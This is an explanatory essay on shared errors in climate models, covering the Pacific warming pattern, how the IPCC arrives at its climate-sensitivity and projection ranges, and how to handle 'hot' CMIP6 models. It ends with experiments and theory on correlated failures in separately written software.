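The western tropical Pacific is warmer than the eastern side because trade winds push warm surface water towards Indonesia, while cold water rises off South America and along the equator. Most models project that greenhouse gases will warm the east faster and weaken this contrast, but it has strengthened since 1979. Part of the eastern equatorial Pacific has cooled, although the eastern tropical Pacific as a whole has warmed slightly. The Southern Ocean has also cooled a little, whereas models simulate warming there.

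Simpson and colleagues compared the observed change in the Pacific contrast from 1979 to 2023 with the change in 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as large as the central estimate from observations. Twenty, or about 4%, had a trend as large as the lowest estimate from 200 versions of the observed record. The mismatch appears in many temperature datasets and for different start and end years, so bad measurements are an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations are internal variability, errors in the forcing data and errors in how models respond to forcing.

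*Why the Pacific is Cooling in a Warming World* (Lee, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Shang-Ping Xie and colleagues make the case for internal variability. When they replaced the Pacific winds in an American model, CESM2, with observed winds, the model simulated the cooling in the east. They also found warming 100 to 200 m below the surface of the western Pacific, which they regard as a fingerprint of slow natural cycles.

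The wind experiment is good evidence that the model's ocean responds realistically to wind, but it does not explain why the real winds strengthened. If greenhouse gases strengthened them in a way the model's atmosphere misses, the experiment would give the same result.

Other studies find that internal variability is not enough to explain the mismatch between models and observations. *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends* (Planton, Vialard and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of simulations reproduce the stronger contrast. Models rarely produce extreme El Niños, so they underestimate how much the contrast varies from decade to decade. Correcting for this raised the share to only about 5%. *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern* (Lin and Watanabe, 2026) concludes that the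 Pacific's own natural cycle cannot account for the mismatch and proposes that the North Atlantic explains part of it.

Wills and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale patterns of recent sea-surface temperature and sea-level pressure change*, used 16 large ensembles and estimated a less than 5% chance that the models' internal variability would produce such differences between modelled and observed changes. They also found mismatches in regions where temperatures vary little from decade to decade, which suggests an error in the models' response to forcing.

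Part of the error may come from the forcing data, most likely the data on aerosols and Antarctic ozone loss. Forcing data may also explain why CMIP5 models did not reproduce the weakening of the northern summer storm tracks. CMIP6 models did reproduce it, and experiments with one model suggest that the improvement came from revised aerosol data.

Researchers have two main explanations for the models' response: long-standing errors in the Pacific's average state may distort how it warms, or the models' link between the Southern Ocean and the tropics may be too weak. Experiments that correct the heat entering the ocean, or steer the Southern Ocean towards its observed temperatures, give some support to each explanation but are inconclusive. According to Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, steering the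 Southern Ocean produces a more realistic Pacific in models whose low clouds respond strongly to sea temperature, a response that most models underestimate.

Several causes could be acting together. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* describes a study that separates a natural oscillation from a second pattern. The second pattern has emerged steadily since the mid-1950s, and the researchers attribute it to carbon dioxide. In their own account, *An Emerging Pacific Climate Change Pattern*, they expect it to keep growing even if the oscillation reverses. Xie's team, by contrast, expects the cooling to end and the Pacific to move towards the models' projections. The next reversal of the oscillation should therefore help to show which expectation is right.

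A longer wait may be necessary, because the response to carbon dioxide may change direction over time. *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, describes simulations in which carbon dioxide was suddenly quadrupled. The eastern Pacific tended to cool within a few years, and stronger warming in the east took over only after several decades. Montanari (2026), in *Equatorial Pacific Warming Pattern Mitigated by Slow Ocean Adjustment*, reports a similar sequence and attributes the later weakening of the east-west temperature contrast to changes in circulation. The models could therefore be right about the end of the century even if they are wrong about the past 40 years.

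### Why the pattern affects climate sensitivity

Warm water in the western Pacific feeds tall storms that heat the upper air across the tropics. If the eastern Pacific stays cool beneath this warm air, moisture collects near the surface and forms low clouds, which reflect sunlight. Climate scientists call this influence of temperature patterns on feedbacks the pattern effect. While the eastern Pacific stays relatively cool, the feedback parameter λ is more negative and the planet warms less for a given forcing.

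Estimates of climate sensitivity from past warming have to allow for the Pacific warming pattern, which may be temporary. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the forcing to date (F) is 2.5 watts per square metre, the warming (ΔT) is 1 °C and the remaining heat gain (N) is 0.8 watts per square metre. The energy budget N = F + λΔT then gives a feedback (λ) of −1.7, and if doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is about 2.4 °C. If a temporary pattern accounts for 0.5 of that feedback, the long-term λ is −1.2 and the sensitivity is about 3.3 °C. If the pattern is instead a lasting response to greenhouse gases, the lower figure is nearer the truth, so the dispute over the Pacific affects estimates of future global warming.

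The Southern Ocean may have a similar influence. *When Neptune nudges dominoes* (Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, 2023) presents the hypothesis that the ocean's cooling between 1979 and 2013 made global feedbacks more negative and so contributed to slower warming then.

The Pacific error also gives less reason for confidence in the models' success on global temperature. CMIP6 runs with more warming in the eastern Pacific tend to have more global warming. Simpson and colleagues found that the planet has warmed more than this relation would predict from the observed Pacific trend. A typical model with a realistic Pacific might therefore warm too little, which suggests that two errors partly cancel in the global average.

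The models' shortfall in the Earth's energy imbalance also appears over a longer period than 2015–2024. Chen, Merlis and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Earth's Energy Imbalance Trend in the Early 21st Century* that the observed imbalance has risen by 0.45 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, more than in coupled models. The Pacific pattern cannot fully explain the shortfall, because models also fall short when given the observed sea temperatures, according to Ceppi and colleagues.

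One high-resolution simulation did match the observed trend, but Chen and colleagues found that it did so through large openings in the Antarctic sea ice that do not appear in observations. A researcher who checked only the global figure would have counted the simulation as a success.

### A finer grid reproduces the cooling

In February 2026, a German team announced that a model with a much finer grid had reproduced the observed Pacific pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* describes a simulation with the institute's ICON model, run at a grid spacing of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere.

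At 5 km resolution, the model can simulate ocean eddies a few tens of kilometres across, which standard CMIP models cannot represent directly. These eddies carry heat towards Antarctica across the current that circles the continent. In the simulation, they carry less heat as the atmosphere warms, while the current carries much of the extra heat from the air to other oceans. The upper 2,000 m of the Southern Ocean's Pacific sector therefore cools.

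Winds and currents then spread the cooling northwards. The high pressure off South America and the trade winds both strengthen. Stronger winds cool the sea by evaporation and favour low clouds, which reflect sunlight and cool the water further. This cloud feedback is strong enough in ICON to produce a realistic amount of cooling in the eastern Pacific, but only a few CMIP models have a strong enough feedback. ICON's finer grid also gives the Andes a more realistic shape, which should help low clouds form off the coast.

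If this explanation is right, dozens of models agreed on the wrong trend partly because their grids were all too coarse to resolve the eddies. Using separate teams and separate code would not have prevented the error, since all the teams faced similar limits on computing power.

The evidence is still thin because the institute describes only one simulation with one model. If ICON behaved like the CMIP models, the probability of a match would have been perhaps 0.2 to 5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But ICON's eddies, clouds and mountains all differ from those in coarser models, and the team has not yet established which features of ICON produced the improvement. A finer version of the American model CESM1 had also come closer to the observed trends, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. The obvious next step is to test whether other fine-grid models give the same result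 by the same mechanism.

### Dry air and winter winds

Nearly all models have simulated a rise in water vapour near the ground over dry regions. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, and the models' humidity rises at close to this rate. Observations show no rise on average. The models get the global total of water vapour right, so the physics of warm air is unlikely to be the cause. A more plausible cause is that the models may supply too much water from the land to the air. The error matters for projections of drought and fire, because drier air pulls more water out of soil and plants.

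Models have failed to reproduce the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951 and its effects on European rainfall. A water planner who relied on the models' agreement could have prepared for the wrong amount of winter rain.

Judgments of how well models simulate changes in European summers can depend greatly on what researchers compare. In their review, Simpson and colleagues list the extra summer warming of western and central Europe as a mismatch between models and observations. But Tiffany Shaw, who co-wrote the review, cited newer work in a 2025 talk and counted the trend in European summer heatwaves among the models' successes, along with the weakening of the Pacific storm track.

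### Errors that survive from phase to phase

Some shared errors have lasted through several phases of CMIP. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a review by Brown, Bischof and colleagues (July 2026), attributes many of them to shared structural assumptions, such as similar formulas for cloud droplets, coarse grids and simplified treatments of land and ocean life.

The best-known error that climate models share is a double band of tropical rain. In the Pacific, most of this rain falls in a band north of the equator, but many models add a second band to the south. The error appeared in CMIP's third, fifth and sixth phases and has shrunk only modestly on average, though the best CMIP6 models have largely removed it. Models also tend to make the Southern Ocean too warm, partly because their clouds let too much sunlight through.

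Over the subtropical oceans, models have too few clouds and make them too bright. These errors partly offset each other, so they are hard to detect from the global average. Clouds in the average CMIP6 model reflect 45.6 watts of sunlight per square metre globally, close to the observed 46 to 48.

Other errors have diminished. No CMIP3 model reproduced the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator switch from eastward to westward and back over about 28 months. Five of 35 models reproduced it in CMIP5, and 15 of 30 in CMIP6. Agreement among models can still mislead, because the ozone file that CMIP6 groups shared contains traces of the real oscillation. In a 2023 experiment cited by Brown and colleagues, this file alone was enough to synchronize the models' oscillations with each other and with observations.

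Antarctic sea ice expanded from 1979 until about 2015, while most models simulated a decline, and then it shrank abruptly. With the recent loss included, the long-term trend lies within the models' range, and some researchers now argue that the models were broadly right. But the match may be due to the timing of the loss, since the models did not reproduce the decades of growth.

Known biases are less dangerous than undiscovered ones, because researchers can correct for them or discount the affected projections. Biases are harder to deal with when they make models agree about the future. CMIP6 models store too little carbon in the soils of the far north, probably because few of them represent permafrost. Their projections of how much soil carbon will change are consistent, even though they disagree about how much carbon plants will add and how much decay will remove. Brown and colleagues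 trace this consistency to a link between plant growth and soil carbon that appears in the models but not in observations, and that makes the two disagreements cancel. They expect more CMIP7 models to treat northern soils realistically, so the projections may diverge as the models improve.

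## From the spread of models to assessed ranges

When the IPCC tells governments how much warming to expect, it has to judge how far to trust the spread of the models, because the spread leaves out any error the models share. In its fourth assessment, in 2007, it gave a "likely" range for each scenario from 40% below to 60% above the average warming of the CMIP3 models. It extended the range further upward to allow for the carbon cycle, since warmer land and oceans may absorb less carbon dioxide.

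### Why a 90% range became only "likely"

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. For the fifth assessment, *Long-term Climate Change* (Collins, Knutti and colleagues, 2013) fitted a bell curve to the warming in the CMIP5 models, on which 90% of results lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the average. Under the highest scenario, the models warm by an average of 3.7 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 °C, which gives a range of 3.7 ± 1.1 °C, or 2.6 to 4.8 °C. *Long-term Climate Change* rated this range as likely, although it would be very likely if the models were a probability sample.

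The downgrade raises the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to as much as 34%. A bell curve with only 66% of its area between 2.6 and 4.8 °C has a standard deviation of 1.15 °C, about 1.7 times that of the models, and its 90% range would run from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In the coexchangeable model of Rougier's team, this corresponds to a κ of up to 1.7, well above the 1.2 they suggested for surface temperature. However, the IPCC published no such curve and described its ranges as expert assessments that "are not probabilistic".

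They reasoned from the transient climate response (TCR). While forcing is rising, warming is roughly proportional to it:

ΔT ≈ TCR × F / F₂

Here F₂ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If F is twice F₂, a model with a TCR of 1.4 °C warms by 2.8 °C and one with a TCR of 2.2 °C warms by 4.4 °C, so uncertainty in TCR produces proportional uncertainty in the projected warming. Experts had already assessed a likely range for TCR from several lines of evidence, and it was similar to the range that held 90% of the CMIP5 models. The range of projected warming was therefore also labelled likely. This label also allowed for uncertainty in the forcing, which was judged to be small compared with uncertainty in the response.

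The rule applied only to global temperature, with high confidence for the end of the century and medium confidence for the middle. The ranges also assume that the concentration of carbon dioxide is known. When 11 models instead calculated it from the highest scenario's emissions, warming by 2100 changed by −0.4 to +0.9 °C.

The rule thus depended on the CMIP5 models happening to spread about as widely as the other evidence allowed, and the next generation of models would not necessarily do the same.

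### The hot models of CMIP6

In CMIP6, equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) ranges from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (Carbon Brief, 2022), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, reports that 18% of the models have an ECS above 5 °C and 27% exceed the most sensitive CMIP5 model. Under the old rule, the likely range for the highest scenario would have reached 6.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by the end of the century.

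In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced most of the rise in average sensitivity to clouds. As the planet warms, low clouds outside the tropics shrink and reflect less sunlight, and this effect is stronger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also proposes the models' treatment of aerosols as a cause. A high ECS alone does not show that a model's clouds got worse, because it may result from an attempt to make the physics more realistic, such as the new treatment of droplets below freezing.

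The stronger reason for doubt is that many of these models warm too fast. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) compares average temperatures in 1975–1985 and 2014–2024. The British model UKESM1-0-LL, with a TCR of 2.79 °C, warms by 1.44 °C between the two periods, while the Japanese MIROC6, with a TCR of 1.55 °C, warms by only 0.54 °C. Models with high TCR generally warm more than the real climate has. One exception is the French CNRM-CM6-1-HR, which has a TCR of 2.48 °C but warms by only 0.84 °C. Hausfather and colleagues add that the very sensitive models tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

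### Three lines of evidence

While these models were arriving, a team led by Steven Sherwood was combining evidence from the understanding of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) estimated effective sensitivity, which is close to ECS but leaves out the slowest adjustments.

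For the first line of evidence, researchers estimate each feedback separately from satellites, detailed cloud simulations and climate models, then sum them to get λ. For the second, they apply the energy budget N = F + λΔT to measured warming and ocean heat uptake, and have to allow for the Pacific pattern.

Past climates supply a much larger change to measure. During the Last Glacial Maximum, ice sheets, dust and low greenhouse gas concentrations produced a forcing of about −8 watts per square metre. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 4 watts and the sensitivity is 3 °C, λ is −1.33 and the planet should have been 6 °C colder than before the industrial era. With a sensitivity of 5 °C, λ is −0.8 and the cooling should have been 10 °C. Reconstructions put the cooling at roughly 5 to 7 °C. Sherwood's team therefore regarded the ice age as strong evidence against sensitivities above 4.5 °C,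 though feedbacks in a cold climate may differ from those in a warm one. Sensitivities below 2 °C were hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

Bayes' rule combines the lines. If S is the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the three bodies of evidence, then

P(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ P(S) × P(E₁ | S) × P(E₂ | S) × P(E₃ | S)

Each of the last three terms is a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity were S. The invented figures below cover only four values of S, all equally probable at the start, with each likelihood scaled so that its highest value is 1.

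| Sensitivity | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedbacks | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Historical warming | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Past climates | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Probability | 10% | 65% | 22% | 3% |

No single line of evidence is decisive here. The feedback evidence alone would leave a 15% chance of 5 °C. Combining the lines by multiplication reduces this to 3%, because three mildly unfavourable results are unlikely to occur together.

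The multiplication is valid only if, for a given sensitivity, errors in the different lines of evidence are independent. They may not be, because the estimates from historical warming and past climates both need a correction for the pattern of sea temperatures, and researchers take that correction from atmosphere models. In the worst case, the historical evidence merely repeats the evidence from past climates and should be left out. Multiplying the other two rows then gives 3 °C a probability of 53%, still the highest, and 5 °C a probability of 6%, twice what it was with all three rows.

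Sherwood's team judged the lines of evidence to be largely independent. Its main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. (Carbon Brief quotes slightly different figures, 2.6 to 4.1 °C and 2.2 to 4.9 °C.) The team then varied the starting probabilities and allowed for uncertainties that are hard to quantify. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C, but the 90% range could widen to 2.0 to 5.7 °C. As in the invented example, the assumptions affected the tails more than the middle.

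Dependence can also arise within a single line of evidence. The team had treated the feedbacks as independent when adding them, except for one well-known pair. Hugo Lambert and colleagues tested that choice and found that allowing for correlations raises the standard deviation of the total feedback by about 30%. Their talk is listed in *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026), a session of the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting.

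Even weak correlations can have this effect. As with dependent models, an average correlation of ρ among n equally uncertain feedbacks multiplies the variance of their sum by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With five feedbacks, a ρ of 0.17 adds 30% to the standard deviation. The effect on sensitivity itself is smaller because the other two lines of evidence also constrain the estimate. Lambert's team found similar correlations in climate models and in observed variability, but cautions that Sherwood's feedback estimates came from different sources, so their errors may be less correlated.

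### The ranges in the sixth assessment

The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, followed Sherwood's approach closely.

| | Best estimate | Likely (66%) | Very likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECS | 3 °C | 2.5–4 °C | 2–5 °C |
| TCR | 1.8 °C | 1.4–2.2 °C | 1.2–2.4 °C |

The new likely range for ECS is half as wide as the fifth assessment's, which was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The sixth assessment was the first not to count the models' own ECS values as a line of evidence, so adding more copies of a very sensitive model would no longer raise the range. Models still affect the result because they help to estimate feedbacks and to correct for sea temperature patterns.

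A range for ECS is not yet a projection, and the IPCC used an emulator to get from one to the other. A common type is a simple energy-budget model with two layers:

C dT/dt = F + λT − γ(T − T_d)

C_d dT_d/dt = γ(T − T_d)

T is the warming of the surface and upper ocean, and T_d is the warming of the deep ocean. C and C_d are the heat capacities of the two layers, and γ sets how fast heat passes between them. A computer solves these equations almost instantly, so researchers can run them thousands of times with different values of λ, γ and the forcing. They choose the values so that ECS and TCR match the assessed ranges. They then run every version through a scenario and calculate the 5th and 95th percentiles of warming.

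The IPCC combined the emulator's results with the average of three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to agree with observed warming. The next table compares the combined result with the unadjusted projections. It gives warming in 2081–2100 above the 1850–1900 average, with 90% ranges, as reproduced by Boardman and colleagues.

| Scenario | CMIP6 models | Assessed |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 (low) | 2.0 °C (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) |
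| SSP2-4.5 (medium) | 2.9 °C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 (high) | 3.9 °C (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 °C (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 (very high) | 4.8 °C (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) |

Almost all the narrowing is at the upper end of the range, which falls by 0.9 °C under the high scenario while the lower end stays the same. The IPCC called the assessed ranges very likely, whereas eight years earlier it had called a 90% range of models only likely. It had more confidence in the new ranges because they rested on evidence from outside the ensemble.

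### What the emulator leaves out

The emulator has structural uncertainty of its own, on a smaller scale, because someone has to choose its equations. Cael and colleagues (2022), in *Climate nonlinearities*, tested how much this choice matters in an even simpler, one-layer model. They compared six versions: one linear, two in which the heat capacity changes with temperature or forcing, two in which the feedback changes in the same ways, and one with an additional slow feedback. They initially gave all six equal probability, then fitted them to temperatures from 1850 to 2020 and weighted them by the fit.

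The version whose feedback depends on temperature fit best but received only 45% of the probability. Under a medium-high scenario, the middle half of all the projections for 2100 spanned a range three times as wide as this version gave alone, so a team that varied only this version's parameters would have reported a third of the uncertainty.

This factor of three does not apply directly to the IPCC's ranges, because the IPCC tied its emulator to assessed values of ECS and TCR, whereas Cael's team relied mostly on the temperature record. The record also led to a doubtful result in the winning version, which implied that the planet becomes less sensitive as it warms. Complex models show the opposite, and the researchers suspect that the recent Pacific pattern skewed the result.

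Anna Zehrung and colleagues reported more reassuring results in the same EGU session. They fitted a two-layer emulator to 12 CMIP6 models at several levels of carbon dioxide, and a constant feedback was enough in most cases. This shows that the emulator can imitate the complex models, but not that the real feedback is constant.

### After the record years of 2023 and 2024

After the record heat of 2023 and 2024, Boardman and colleagues tested whether the assessed ranges were too low. They used an emergent constraint on 31 CMIP6 models to estimate TCR from warming since 1975. With data up to 2019, the estimate was 1.76 °C, with a 90% range of 1.21 to 2.30 °C. Adding five more years of data raised it to 1.81 °C (1.28 to 2.33 °C), which is almost identical to the IPCC's estimate. The most sensitive CMIP6 models lie above this range. Projections for the end of the century barely changed, at 2.7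 °C under the medium scenario and 1.7 °C under the low one. They conclude that the record years do not justify higher ranges and that keeping warming below 2 °C remains possible.

Earlier studies of this type had put TCR at about 1.7 °C. Most of the difference comes from revised temperature records, which show more warming since 2000 than earlier versions did. These revisions changed the estimate more than two record-breaking years did. The result is not very sensitive to natural fluctuations. When the team multiplied its allowance for them by 2.7, the largest discrepancy it found in any model, the range widened only to 1.18 to 2.42 °C. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the fitted line. The fit also treats the 31 models as separate points, although three come from one French centre.

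ECS is less settled than TCR, because recent warming provides little information about how feedbacks will change over centuries. Ragnhild Skeie, also in the EGU session, estimated ECS from surface and ocean temperatures, with best values of 1.9 to 2.2 °C, and found that the record years made little difference. She then applied her method to simulations by four CMIP6 models, whose true ECS is known. Estimates from different runs of the same model varied by 0.6 °C for one model and by 4.1 °C for another, and most were below the model's true ECS. The real climate provides only one run, so a low estimate from the historical record is weak evidence for a low ECS.

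Other evidence suggests higher climate sensitivity. Some studies of warm periods millions of years ago are consistent with about 4 °C, and James Hansen and colleagues argue for 4.5 °C based on the planet's recent darkening. Finer grids may also raise estimates. Hauke Schmidt and colleagues ran the ICON atmosphere model at 20, 10 and 5 km, and each refinement made its feedback more positive. The total change was about as large as the spread among CMIP6 models in the same experiment, though the result at 5 km was still within that spread. In contrast, Kyriaki Bimpiri and colleagues found that models with moderate sensitivity best match the size of the Earth's energy imbalance.

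### What to do with models that run too hot

The IPCC's assessed projections cover global temperature and sea level. A researcher studying maize yields in Kenya needs daily rainfall and temperature from the models themselves, and if she averages all the CMIP6 models, her results will include more warming than the IPCC considers probable. Hausfather and colleagues make two recommendations for researchers in her position.

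One option is to drop any model whose transient climate response (TCR) lies outside the likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This removes 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely follows the IPCC's assessed warming. Screening by equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) works about as well but removes 60%. The hot models would be kept for studies of unlikely but severe outcomes.

The other is to organise results by warming level instead of by date. For a warming of 2 °C, researchers take from each simulation the years in which the global average temperature is about 2 °C above pre-industrial. A hot model might get there in 2035 and a cool one in 2060, but both can contribute to the same estimate of drought in a 2 °C world, so all the models remain in use. The method does not estimate when 2 °C will arrive, so researchers also need an emulator or assessed projection. Its results can mislead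 where the speed of warming or the location of aerosol pollution affects the outcome.

Screening is cruder than the evidence requires because it gives no weight to models with an ECS above 5 °C. If ECS has about a 5% chance of exceeding that value, the 18% of models above it are over-represented, but weighting each of them a quarter as much as the other models would correct this.

Several climate scientists objected to discounting high-sensitivity models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) did so in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024) supported the objection in *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity*, which found no general relation between a model's sensitivity and the changes it projects for a region. In the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity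 climate models*, Ranjini Swaminathan warns that excluding models because of their sensitivity could mean ignoring outcomes that are "potentially serious and realistic". For example, a model may be too sensitive because of how it simulates clouds over the Southern Ocean and still simulate the Indian monsoon better than any other model.

Later work shows that severe regional change depends substantially on factors other than global sensitivity. A 2026 study by Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues, described in Nature Asia, compared 42 models at 2 °C of global warming. In ten of them, drought in the main crop-growing regions was worse than the average projection for 4 °C. The worst projection of heavy rain in populated areas at 2 °C exceeded the average projection for 3 °C. Because the models were compared at the same global temperature, sensitivity cannot directly explain these differences.

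Hausfather and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that projections of drought in the American south-west vary widely for reasons largely unrelated to sensitivity, and their warming-level method keeps every model. The objection therefore applies mainly to the TCR screen, which tests how fast the planet warms in a model, not how well the model simulates rain. A food agency that used only screened models could exclude some of the worst projected droughts for no good reason. The share of models, ten out of 42, also cannot be read as a 24% probability. Nobody has yet produced an estimate for regional drought that draws on evidence from outside the models, as Sherwood's team did for global sensitivity.

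## How independent separately built software and learned models are

Nobody can yet count how often climate models' projections for 2100 are wrong together. Engineers can do this for software by running several versions of a program on a million inputs and counting the shared failures, and researchers now do much the same with language models.

Software engineers developed the idea of N-version programming in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a thousand cases, and they fail independently, two will fail together once in a million. Aircraft designers were relying on separately written programs by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two such programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ.

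### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program has to check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and return 241 true-or-false results.

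The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

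Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed.

Physical distance between the programmers did little to make their programs fail independently. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

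About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

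Programs with the same mistake could fail on different inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail together on only eight inputs. Many joint failures came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The link between these faults was the calculation that a particular input required. A search for shared code, like the one used to build the family trees of climate models, would miss this kind of dependence.

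Voting still helped a lot. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

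### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming rather than their method. They said that the testing was inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

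Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its six programs. Later testing found five more faults in those programs, two of them identical, a much higher proportion than before. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ.

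The critics' case appears in this reply only through quotations that Knight and Leveson chose. But a separate experiment supports Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, covered 20 programs from four universities and used a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected independence, and one of their critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

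All these university experiments used small programs written by students. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, though Knight and Leveson point out that the reverse is also possible, since students' errors may be more random. Knight and Leveson limited their formal conclusion to the one problem they tested, and objected mainly to assuming independence to claim extremely low failure rates.

Such claims are very hard to check. US aviation rules in effect allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours. By Littlewood and colleagues' arithmetic, 99% confidence in that rate would require about 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at this level, and that the other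 arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

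P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the square of the average failure rate, which is what we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each input in a difficult 1% causes half of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 100 times higher. If one program has failed, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

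Voting does not change the average failure rate in this example. On a hard input, each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority of any odd number of them. The system fails on 0.5% of inputs whether it has one program or 101. If 40% of programs failed on each hard input, adding programs would eventually remove almost all the failures. If 60% failed, each added pair of programs would raise the system's failure rate, from 0.6% with one program towards 1%.

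Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of versions needed to meet a strict reliability target. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough for a failure rate below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes 17.

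Clouds smaller than a grid cell may similarly be a problem that is hard for every climate modelling group. However, the difficulty model cannot predict how large the effect will be in a new project, because estimating θ would require many separately written versions.

### Using different methods on purpose

If some inputs are hard only for people who work in a certain way, it should help to make the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

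P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. In the earlier example, each method produces programs that fail half the time on 1% of inputs. If that 1% is the same for both methods, both programs fail on 0.25% of inputs. If half of the hard inputs are the same, both fail on 0.125%. If none are, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

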